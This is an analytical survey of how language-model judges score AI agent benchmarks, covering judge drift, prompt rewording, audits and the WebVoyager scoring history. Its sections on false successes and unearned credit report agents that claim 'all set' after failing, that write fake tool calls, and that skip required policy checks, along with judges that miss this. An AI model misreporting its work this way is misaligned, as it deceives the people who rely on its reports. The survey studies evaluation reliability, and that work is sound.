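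The two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. Their independent labels agreed reasonably well on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (kappa 0.69). They agreed less on whether the agent had been right to change the database or leave it alone (0.48), and least on policy compliance (0.32). After they met to clarify the policy compliance criterion and labelled the runs again, kappa on that criterion was 0.31.

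The annotators disagreed about at least one question on 62 of the 120 runs and settled these by discussion. Im repeated the analysis using only the labels the annotators had agreed on independently, and the main results held, except that the graders' ranking on policy compliance changed. Ten of the 11 forbidden writes were in this smaller set, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all ten with and without the policy.

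The comparison with the database depends on a small judge model, though not on these labels. GPT-5.6 Sol graded only the 120 labelled runs, and its false pass rate without the policy was 30%, compared with 92% for the main judge. The 92% shows the risk of using a cheap judge without checking it, but it is a poor estimate of how a better judge would do. All the judge models came from OpenAI.

### Agents that claim to have finished

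Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested judges from several companies on 9,876 runs from the public tau2-bench leaderboard. Eight models served as agents, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed the database comparison. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent's last message claimed success, for instance by saying that a refund had gone through. These false successes, as Advani calls them, made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

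Advani identified claims of success by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". A manual check of 200 failed runs matched the resulting labels 91.5% of the time. A run can be labeled a false success even if the agent's statement was true, for example when the agent cancels a booking against the rules and correctly reports the cancellation.

Five judge models, each with five different prompts, graded a sample of the runs. Advani measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing would give 50%, and the best result was 64%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that left out the agent's last message. By a similar measure, Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 93% on the AgentRewardBench runs, but those runs included all kinds of failure, while Advani chose only failures where the agent sounded successful.

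Missing information does not seem to be the main reason for the poor results, because giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the benchmark's own task specification raised its result only from 57.6% to 63.2%. The agent's tone had a much larger effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failure 0.27 to 0.36 more likely in failed runs where the agent admitted failing than in those where it used confident language. Judges may therefore miss a failure when the agent wrongly says "all set".

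The transcripts do contain clues that these judges missed. Advani used recorded outcomes to train a simple program to recognise false successes from word patterns in the agent's last message. It scored about 83% on tasks outside its training data, but only about 67% when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Such a program needs recorded outcomes from the same kind of work, so it cannot simply replace a judge where none exist.

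### Credit for work that left no evidence

Researchers can also use recorded actions and files to audit a judge after it has graded a run. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks from 22 benchmarks. A judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, contributed to 4,096 of the scores. In a pilot, it had sometimes credited agents that did no real work or did not save a required file.

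For the audit, simple rules picked out positive scores with little evidence behind them, based on features such as how much the agent had written and whether it had used a tool or saved a file. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then examined the run, the files, the rubric and the first judge's reasons. The rules flagged 182 scores, and the second model found 143 of them unsupported. The team reset these to zero. They fell into five groups:

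| What happened in the run | Scores reset |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of room, leaving the task unfinished | 86 |
| The judge credited the agent with an answer that appeared only in the rubric | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but never ran the tool | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time but still received credit | 4 |

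In one task, the agent had to identify an author's cause of death from a picture of a book and save the answer in a file. The agent wrote the right answer inside what looked like a command to save the file, and the judge gave full credit even though no file appeared. Another task asked which locations in a table had unusual areas or populations. The agent answered that there were none, but the judge praised it for finding the two locations named in the reference answer.

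The team ran 12 of the models on its own hardware, with limited room for long runs, and accessed the other 30 through commercial services. Based on the number of judged tasks per model, the audit reset about 10% of the judge-involved scores for the local models and 0.7% for the commercial ones. Without the audit, the gap between the two groups would have looked smaller than it was, because the judge gave the weaker local agents more unearned credit.

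Human experts scored 100 of the runs independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original scores differed from theirs by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores by 0.049. This is encouraging, but changing about five runs from full credit to none would be enough to produce an improvement of that size. The audit can also only lower scores, so it cannot correct cases where the judge marked a successful run as a failure. Its rules are unlikely to flag an agent that worked at length and saved the wrong file, so the 143 cases are probably only some of the runs that the judge wrongly passed.

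### Checking the records first

ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on business tasks, uses the judge for much less. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer who wants a quiet hotel room away from lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but its special requests field is still empty.

Each run starts with a fresh copy of the same records. The agent can change them only through the task's tools, and a simulated customer provides details such as the booking number when asked. At the end, code compares the whole database with the expected one. For the quiet-room task, the request must appear on the booking and the support ticket must be marked as solved. A judge model checks only whether the agent told the customer that the preference was subject to availability, because there are too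 many acceptable ways to say this for an exact-word check to work.

According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* for a version of the benchmark, each run either passes or fails, and technical breakdowns are reported separately instead of counting against the agent. The agent cannot see the grading code, which makes it harder to pass the checks without doing the task.

Microsoft tested 12 models on 507 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, 65.4%. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks but passed all 20 attempts on only 25%. Every attempt began with identical records, so differences in the starting data cannot explain the variation between attempts. The customer's replies could still vary, because another model wrote them.

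Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by their main cause. On average across the models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup in 77.5% of them. In another 12.1% it made a wrong change, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change it needed to make. Only 7.9% failed mainly because of what the agent told the customer. Most of the failures involved the agent's actions, where code can often check the result directly. Microsoft does not report how often the judge answers its narrow questions incorrectly.

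### What the final state misses

Microsoft recommends checking the final records and generally ignoring the steps the agent took to produce them. An agent might skip an unnecessary lookup or work in a different order and still get the right result, but sometimes doing the job properly requires a lookup.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. If the customer is telling the truth, an agent that cancels without checking the booking date leaves the database in the same state as one that checks. The agent that skips the check would break the airline's rules if the customer were lying.

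To find such cases, the team had a language model turn the airline's policy into code. For each change an agent made, they ran the relevant code to see what information it needed, then checked whether an earlier lookup in the run had supplied it. They tested six agents on a corrected version of the tau2-bench airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Depending on the agent, 8% to 17% of the runs in which it changed the database had a correct final state but a missing check, and the database comparison passed all of them.

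One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the best version of the detector matched those labels exactly. The check agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available. The team had added two tools to the benchmark, including one for looking this up directly, although agents could also get the information by searching for flights. The rate might therefore differ with the original tools.

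A later count, in *PolicyGuide* (2026), produced higher figures. In runs that had passed, an ordinary agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes on the original τ-bench. That study also counted other problems, such as invented statements to customers, and used LLM judges for some of them. These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that agents became more or less careful. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn list further problems that grading by outcome can miss, including unsafe tool use and sending work through the wrong process.

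The final database also contains little information about the conversation. An agent can process the right refund but tell the customer the wrong amount. If it cancels the wrong booking and then restores it exactly, the final records may look untouched. The database is also unchanged whether the agent properly refuses a request or does nothing, as with the impossible tasks in τ-bench.

The stored answer can also be too narrow. In Im's sample, the database comparison marked as failures 9 of the 55 runs that people considered fully correct. Programmed checks on web tasks similarly reject some valid answers.

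A judge that reads the whole run could notice a skipped check or a false statement, but judging compliance with a policy has proved difficult. Labeling every run compliant would have matched Im's final human labels on 68.8% of runs. None of the four main graders did better, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document matched the labels on only 46.0%.

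## Experiments that change the judge's prompt, inputs or model

To find out what affects a judge's verdicts, researchers change its prompt, inputs or model, one at a time, and regrade the same agent runs. These experiments also show how much a score can change when a team reuses a benchmark with a judge prompt that does not closely match the original.

### What can drift

A team can change a benchmark's judge in many small ways, sometimes without noticing. The table shows whether each change should raise or lower the pass rate if everything else stays the same.

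| Setting | Example of a change | Expected effect on pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | Only the end result counts, not the steps | Up |
| Strictness | "Fail when in doubt" replaces "pass if the main goal was met" | Down |
| Partial credit | A run must meet every criterion instead of earning a share of the points | Down |
| Blocked or unfinished runs | They drop out of the calculation instead of scoring zero | Up |
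| Agent's final answer | The judge now sees it | Usually up |
| Split votes | A tie counts as a failure instead of a pass | Down |
| Unreadable verdicts | They count as failures instead of dropping out | Down |
| Judge model | A newer version replaces the old one | Either way |
| Temperature | The judge's replies become more random | Either way, with less stable verdicts |

Partial credit alone can make an agent's score much higher. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, gives each task 3 to 13 weighted criteria and reports both the average score and the "perfect rate", the share of runs that meet every criterion. If an agent had a 90% chance of meeting each of six equally weighted criteria, independently of the others, its average score would be 90% and its perfect rate would be 53%.

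Benchmarks also differ in how they score runs that never finish. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on professional spreadsheets, excludes attempts that end in an error, including those that exceed its 60-minute limit. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores errors, time-outs and safety refusals as zero under its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. If 45 of 100 attempts pass and 10 time out, the pass rate is 50% when time-outs are excluded and 45% when they count as failures. *GDP.xlsx* does grade attempts that reach its 200-turn limit, treating them as empty responses, so an unfinished attempt counts against an agent only if it reaches the turn limit before the time limit.

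The limits can change too. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a coding benchmark, raised its limit from 250 to 500 steps for newer models. The newer models should therefore leave fewer runs unfinished than older ones did, even with the same judge.

### Rewording the instructions on fixed agent runs

The closest test of how a judge's prompt is worded concerns safety rather than task success. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges the record of an agent's run and a written safety policy, and asked whether the run was safe. They changed the policy while keeping the runs fixed.

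Some changes to the policy were meant to preserve its meaning. A language model rearranged sentences, replaced words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from") or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as scope and exceptions, and accepted it only if all three agreed that none of them had changed. Other changes deliberately relaxed the policy, for example by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations".

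Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical, so the team graded each run three times with the original policy and measured how often the verdicts differed. They subtracted that rate from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite.

| Judge model | Changes with an identical prompt | Additional changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
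|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Relaxing the policy changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, all but one from unsafe to safe. This raised the share of runs rated safe by 32 to 71 percentage points, although the agents' behavior had not changed. Rewording that kept the meaning the same had a much smaller effect. The verdict changes it causes can also go in both directions and cancel out, so 3.6 points of additional changes could move the pass rate by anywhere from 0 to 3.6 points.

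GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on 7% to 9% of runs after each kind of equivalent rewrite, but it changed almost as many when the wording stayed the same. Without the identical repeats, these changes would look like sensitivity to wording. After accounting for the repeats, the effect of rewording was too small to distinguish from zero for both GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Moving the exceptions to the front produced 9.1 points of additional verdict changes for DeepSeek and 6.4 for Claude Haiku. Rewording also changed verdicts on clear cases, which humans labeled the same under a strict and a lenient standard. A judge's sensitivity also depends on the policy text. Among the four cheaper models, the effect was smallest for GPT-5.4 mini under this policy but largest for it under a second one.

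Gemini's result depends heavily on how one counts unreadable replies. In 153 of 735 comparisons, its answer to the reworded policy was not in the required format. Weng and colleagues left these comparisons out when calculating the 7.6-point figure. Counting each as a changed verdict raises the figure to 26.6 points.

Judgments of task success probably depend less on such wording, since "is the room cancelled?" leaves less to interpretation than "is this safe?" The team also chose ambiguous runs for half of its sample from ASSEBench, one of its two sources, although such runs make up only about 10% of the full ASSEBench set. The shift of 32 to 71 points is therefore not an estimate of how much wording affects WebJudge or any other task judge. But task judges also have strictness rules, such as WebJudge's rule about search filters, and changing one may change their verdicts.

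### What the judge checks and what it sees

A judge can fail to use necessary evidence even when that evidence is in its input. Mohammadi tested this on the simulated support desk by separately varying the judge's input and its instructions on what to check.

The judge caught every fault that didn't show in the agent's reply only when it was given the agent's steps and instructed to check them. When it was instructed to check each step but given only the reply, it could not distinguish these faulty runs from the correct originals. When it was given every step but instructed to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, its flagging rate was 69 percentage points higher for the faulty runs than for the originals. It still caught every refund made without the required check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases where the agent had used the wrong tool. These results come from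 one small model, with 14 billion parameters, on one simulated support desk.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed the inputs on a broader set of 1,019 human-labelled runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Its judges normally receive the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's actions and reasoning. Removing all the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6%. Choosing different screenshots barely affected accuracy, though it changed 5% to 7% of the verdicts.

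For comparison, the same judge with the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts when Sun's team raised the temperature to 0.7. The screenshots changed no more than that (5% to 7%), but the main tests used the least random setting, where repeats would presumably vary less, so some of the change may be a real effect of the screenshots. The effect of the text is far too large for this randomness to explain, and it fits the earlier evidence that judges rely on the agent's own account.

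A single remark about the agent can matter more than any of these inputs. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that are also agents. It inserted a cue that the agent being judged had performed well or badly, whichever contradicted the judge's original verdict, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

| Runs from | Wrong after a negative cue | Wrong after a positive cue |
|---|---|---|
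| AJ-Bench, Postgres databases | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench, file system | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench, deep search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

In the Postgres row, the judges changed their verdict to fail on 61% of the successful runs they had correctly passed. On four of the five sets, they were easier to push towards failing good work than towards passing bad work. A benchmark's judge prompt would not normally contain such a remark, but an earlier grader's verdict left in the record might have the same effect. A team that grades runs a second time should therefore remove the first result.

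### Editing the run instead of the prompt

Another approach keeps the judge the same and changes what it grades, so that researchers know the right verdict in advance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the RAND Corporation that does this. Most of its tests use short texts, but one uses 16 agent transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark about whether agents carry out harmful requests. A language model made two edited versions of each transcript, one to break the grading rubric and one to satisfy it.

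| Judge model | Violations missed (of 16) | Acceptable transcripts rejected (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 transcripts correctly, but Opus would have reported a pass rate of 63% and Gemini 44%, when the correct rate was 50%. This illustrates that equally accurate judges can produce different pass rates, but it is weaker evidence about which of these models is stricter. The two differed by only three errors of each kind (wrong passes and wrong fails), which could easily be luck with so few transcripts, and a person had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to contain violations.

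Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, used the same idea for research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They inserted one fault into a copy of an agent's reasoning, tool use or final report, and two people checked each pair. Judges scored both versions, and a judge counted as right only if it gave the original a higher score. The set has 472 pairs.

No judge did well. The best results were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports, so even the best judges often missed faults that the annotators had confirmed. A result below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing, because a judge that gives both versions the same score counts as wrong.

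Judges noticed more faults when they graded a single step or passage instead of the whole run or report. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 31 points on reasoning and 24 on reports. Grading the whole run or report worked better for a few faults that only make sense in context, such as a report that drifts away from the question.

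This comparison makes the narrow approach look somewhat better than it would in a benchmark, because the judge is shown the faulty step directly. In a benchmark, the location of the fault is unknown, so the judge would have to grade every step, and each extra verdict is another chance to reject a good run. The experiment measures whether judges prefer the original version, not how often they would fail a correct run, so it doesn't show how step-by-step grading would affect a pass rate.

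Adding a rubric made judges more accurate on reports but not reliably on reasoning. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in grading single passages of a report from 23.2% to 56.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-32B in grading single reasoning steps from 34.3% to 21.4%. A detailed rubric gives the judge more to check, and a weak model may do all of the checks badly.

### Rewording experiments on short texts

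*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the largest study of rewording, uses 880 items from existing collections with human labels, none of them agent runs. The judges had to decide whether a statement was correct, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose which of two passages was more relevant to a query, or choose the better of two answers.

Each item had two instructions with the same intended meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge received each instruction twice. The team measured how often the judge agreed with itself when the wording stayed the same and how often when it changed. The difference is the drop in agreement due to rewording, which is comparable to the additional changes that Weng and colleagues measured. If a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of identical prompts, the team reports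 its result but leaves it out of the averages, because its agreement has little room to fall further.

The table shows the average loss for the judges that met this condition, out of 25 tested. The other columns show Claude Haiku 4.5, called both directly and through an agent harness.

| Task | Average loss from rewording | Haiku called directly: self-agreement | Loss | Haiku in a harness: self-agreement | Loss |
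|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | 99.8% | 20.6 | 68.4% | 12.4 |
| Correctness | 5.7 points | 100.0% | 4.4 | 91.0% | 1.0 |
| Preference | 4.5 points | 96.5% | 8.1 | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| Relevance | 3.4 points | 99.0% | 5.8 | 82.9% | 2.9 |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which lets a small change in wording move a rating from 3 to 4. When the team reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. In a benchmark that converts scores from 1 to 5 into pass or fail, such a change should therefore alter fewer verdicts than scores.

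Rewording the prompt seemed to matter less in the harness, but only because Haiku's ratings had become so inconsistent. Haiku gave an identical prompt the same coherence rating 68.4% of the time, down from 99.8% with direct calls. The harness sent items in batches of fifty, and the team could not set the temperature. The experiment does not show which of these caused the drop. A team that tests its judge with direct calls and then runs it in a harness should repeat the test there.

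Bellibatlu and colleagues tested several models from the same companies, and such models tend to behave alike. After allowing for that, the losses on coherence and correctness were reliably larger than two points, which the team had set as the smallest effect that matters, but the losses on preference and relevance were not. The team published all the paired instructions but did not have anyone independently confirm that the instructions in each pair mean the same thing.

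Dev and colleagues tested judges on short texts without correcting for how much the judges' grades vary when the same text is repeated. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges averaged 37.5% in a consistency test with exact copies, but 60% with paraphrased essays. Paraphrasing is very unlikely to have made the essays easier to grade, and each test used only ten essays, so the scores mostly reflect noise in the judges' grading. The paper's conclusion that layout affects judges more than meaning does is therefore weak.

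The method behind these results and the warning about harnesses also apply to agent benchmarks. The effects may differ in size, because an agent's run contains hundreds of actions or screenshots and the judge has to find the evidence before weighing it. The figures for yes-or-no questions are at least similar. Rewording led to a loss of 5.7 points on correct statements in *JudgeSense*, and to changes ranging from a 0.8-point gain to a 7.6-point loss on Weng's agent runs. Neither study measured how much rewording changes the share of agent tasks counted as solved.

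### Changing the judge model

Changing the judge model while keeping the prompt and inputs fixed can change a score substantially. Sun and colleagues gave 27 models the same instructions and the same set of runs, 43% of which people had passed. The published error rates imply pass rates of 42% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 46% with Claude Opus 4.8, 59% with GPT-4o and 74% with Qwen3-VL-30B.

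Changing the judge model can have little effect when the judge is used for only a few checks. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working in several languages, uses code for five of its seven checks and a judge for the other two, which concern emails and notes. Replacing the judge with either of two other models changed the pass rate on those two checks by at most 2.4 points and left the ranking of the agents unchanged.

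A newer or larger model is not necessarily a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested larger versions of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on four collections of short texts. Of 18 comparisons between a model and the next one up, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. The MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points. But two judges with the same accuracy can produce different pass rates, as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the edited transcripts. A team therefore has to grade the same runs with both models before swapping them, even if it finds no gain in accuracy.

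Yang and colleagues also could not explain some of their results. In one experiment, two judges debated which answer was better, and for some pairs the final verdicts were 30 points more accurate than the first ones. The software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first reply, and it did not log how often this happened. Part of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from judges giving readable replies later. In an agent benchmark, a rule that counts unreadable judge replies as failures would lower scores just as invisibly.

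When a judge returns a probability, the cut-off is also part of the judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* applied a 50% cut-off to a small model, Kev-4B, and to larger models grading the same 292 web runs. People passed 32% of the runs. The cut-off was too low for Kev-4B, whose precision of 65.3% and recall of 88.0% imply a pass rate of about 42%, and too high for the larger models, which passed between 12% and 26%.

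A judge's verdicts can also change when the model's name and version stay the same. Mohammadi ran one model in August and October 2026 with the same prompt and a temperature of zero, but used newer software to serve the model in October. The judge that saw only the agent's reply changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs. It rejected 33 of the 100 correct runs in August and 23 in October. The judge that checked each step changed only 8 verdicts. A judge without enough evidence has to guess, and its guesses seem to change easily.

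### How leaderboards control the judge

The Online-Mind2Web leaderboard fixes most of the settings to deal with drift. Teams that submit automatic scores must use WebJudge with o4-mini. The action list may contain only actions such as clicking or typing, not the agent's final response or other comments. Agents must start from the website named in the task instead of a search engine. Human-graded results have a separate leaderboard, and the organisers publish the human labels and WebJudge's verdicts for each task.

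These rules make it harder to gain points by choosing a lenient judge. They do not show whether o4-mini is still accurate on agents much stronger than the ones people graded in 2025. The human leaderboard can reveal a loss of accuracy if strong agents appear on both leaderboards.

Artificial Analysis has disclosed changes to how it grades SWE-Atlas-QnA, a Scale AI benchmark in its coding index that asks agents 124 questions about how software works. In July 2026, the company switched from giving partial credit to requiring answers to meet every criterion. In September, it matched Scale's published grading, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. In October, it replaced that judge with GPT-6 Luna, took five votes on each criterion instead of one, and reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria to make the verdicts more consistent.

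Questions have more than ten criteria on average, so a judge that wrongly fails 2% of criteria, independently of each other, will reject about a fifth of the answers that meet all of them. Clearer criteria and five votes should reduce such errors and raise the pass rate. The new judge model could raise or lower it. Because all three changes were made at once, a difference between an agent's September and October scores cannot be attributed to any one of them.

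Artificial Analysis renamed the benchmark SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA and published the new criteria and judge settings. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page describes the benchmark as "By Scale AI, grading adjusted by Artificial Analysis", so readers can see that a score of 50% there is not the same measurement as 50% on Scale's own leaderboard.

### Keeping a flawed prompt or repairing it

One reason to keep a flawed judge prompt is that new scores remain comparable with old ones. If the flaw lowers every agent's score by about three points, the ranking stays the same and readers can adjust for the error. A fixed prompt also stops a team from trying several versions and publishing the one that favours its own agent.

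But an unchanged judge makes errors at different rates for different agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 15 automatic graders on the AgentRewardBench runs and compared agents on the same tasks. All 15 wrongly passed failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than those by the other agents, by 5.0 points on average. All 15 passed Llama 3.3's failures less often, by 6.7 points on average. For some graders, the difference was within the margin of error. Failures by better agents may look more like successes. If so, a prompt that is too lenient would overrate each new generation of agents a little more, and keeping it would make progress look faster than it was.

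Scores from a repaired prompt aren't comparable with earlier ones, but teams that kept the old runs can grade them with both versions and publish both results. This costs far less than running the agents again. When Terminal-Bench corrected its programmed checks for version 4.1, Artificial Analysis applied the new checks to each attempt's saved output. The same approach works for an LLM judge. If the repaired prompt changes 20 failures to passes and 5 passes to failures across 300 runs, the score rises by 5 points, and the team should report all 25 changes. People should also relabel a sample of the runs.

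If the runs still exist, it is usually better to repair the prompt and use both the old and repaired versions for one round of scoring. If the runs no longer exist, a team can keep the old prompt for comparisons with past results and use the repaired one for everything else, but it should not rank scores from the two prompts together.

In either case, a report has to disclose enough for someone else to run the same judge:

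- the full judge prompt, including any rubric, and every input the judge received, especially whether it saw the agent's final answer;
- the exact judge model, the date, the temperature and reasoning settings, and whether the judge ran directly or inside a harness;
- the number of votes, the rule for ties and any cut-off applied to a probability or score;
- how many verdicts were unreadable and how many runs were blocked, timed out or ended in an error, with the rule for each;
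- how often the judge changes its verdict when it grades the same runs again.

A team that keeps a flawed prompt should describe the flaw and use labelled runs to estimate how much the flaw changes the scores of weak and strong agents. If the team fixes the prompt instead, it should list each change, report the old and new scores on the same runs, and mark the change in the benchmark's name so that people who copy only the name and score still see it.

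## The same runs scored by different judges: WebVoyager and its successors

WebVoyager is both a web agent and the benchmark built to test it. In January 2024, the agent completed 59.1% of the tasks. A year later, OpenAI reported 87% for its own agent. Agents had improved, but teams had also dropped some tasks, rewritten others and replaced the judge.

### GPT-4V as the first judge

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. Most tasks ask for information, such as a recipe with at least four stars. Only 22.3% had answers stable enough to list in full, so the researchers relied mainly on human graders and also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, as a cheaper substitute.

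The human graders saw every screenshot and action. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, and replied with an explanation followed by "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". Its prompt instructed it to fail any run that completed only part of the task, to rely on the screenshot if the answer contradicted it, and to accept anything in the answer that no screenshot showed.

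That last rule lets invented claims through. If an agent reports a room for £80 and no screenshot shows a price, the rule requires the judge to accept the £80. The rule may have made sense for a judge that saw only a few screenshots, because the price could have been on an earlier page.

Three people graded 300 of the runs and agreed on a final label for each. The team compared these labels with GPT-4V's verdicts, varying the number of screenshots:

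| Screenshots shown | Pass rate | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The three people had agreed with each other about equally well before discussing the runs, with a kappa of 0.70. Later papers often cite the 85.3% in support of the judge, but it is evidence about short runs, because the agent could take at most 15 steps.

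He's team also had three judge models grade agents built on the same three models:

| Judge model | Agent built on GPT-4V | Agent built on Claude 3 Opus | Agent built on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Each judge gave its highest score to the agent built on its own model. The lead was less than two points for GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which could be chance. Claude 3 Opus put its own agent 6.5 points ahead, while the other two judges put that agent last. GPT-4o scored every agent 2.6 to 8.6 points higher than GPT-4V did. Many later teams used GPT-4o as the judge, some because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4V, and this change alone probably raised their scores.

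### How later teams graded their agents

*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard protocol as giving the judge the final answer and the last 15 screenshots. In 2024, 15 screenshots covered a whole run. Browser Use, a later agent, averaged 36 steps on the Google Flights tasks, so the same limit would leave out more than half of a typical run. The missing screenshots and the rule about believing the answer together make it easier for an unsupported claim to pass.

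*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compiles the methods behind 11 published results. The table shows eight of them. The details for Operator and Browser Use come from the companies' own reports.

| Agent | Tasks used | Grading | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | 643 | LLM judge, 1 screenshot | 53% |
| Runner H | Unknown | LLM judge, 5 screenshots | 67% |
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per run | 73.2% |
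| Convergence | 640 | LLM judge, 15 screenshots, then people checked every run | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per run | 83.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | LLM judge | 85.8% |
| Operator | 608 | LLM judge, GPT-4o | 87% |
| Browser Use | 586 | LLM judge, then people checked failed and uncertain runs | 89.1% |

These scores can't be used to rank the agents. In He et al.'s experiment, showing the judge all the screenshots instead of the last one raised the pass rate by more than 10 points on the same runs. Wilbur might therefore have scored well above 53% if its judge had seen all of them.

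Some teams also made the tasks easier. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars. Wilbur and Agent-E counted a run as a failure if a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, stopped the agent. Most of the other teams did not say how they handled CAPTCHAs.

### Browser Use's "unknown" label

Browser Use's 89.1% comes from *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, a report by its co-founder, Zunic. Zunic considered the original judge poor, so the team changed the prompts slightly and added a third verdict, "unknown", for uncertain cases. People then reviewed the runs marked "unknown" or "failed" and corrected the verdicts, but did not review the runs that the judge had passed.

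As Akkil and colleagues point out, this procedure favours a high score. Reviewers can correct the verdict on a successful run that the judge rejected, but they never see a failed run that it passed. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks and the judge passes 45% of the failed runs, the rate that Rosset and colleagues measured for the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o on 140 runs. If reviewers restore every successful run that the judge rejected, the team will report 80% + 0.45 × 20%, or 89%. Browser Use's judge may have passed a much smaller share of failed runs, because the "unknown" label sent doubtful runs to a person. Checking a random sample of the passes would have shown how many were wrong.

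The team also removed 55 tasks it considered impossible, though Akkil's team considers many of them difficult but possible. Counting all 55 as failures would lower the score from 89.1% to about 81%. Zunic disclosed these changes and published the code and the list of removed tasks, so readers can see how the team reached its score.

Browser Use later built a new judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yue reports in *How we built scalable evaluation infrastructure for AI web agents* that it agrees with human labels on 87% of 200 runs. The team also used those runs to choose between versions of the judge, so agreement on new runs may be lower. Yue calls the judge "unbiased when wrong" and says that repeated runs and judgments reduce the effect of its errors. However, repetition does not remove consistent errors, and errors that cancel out for one agent may not cancel out for another.

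### Operator at 87% and at 68.6%

OpenAI announced the 87% in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind Operator. Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on a revised set of tasks with human graders and found a success rate of 68.6%. Most of them work at Emergence AI, which develops the rival Agent-E.

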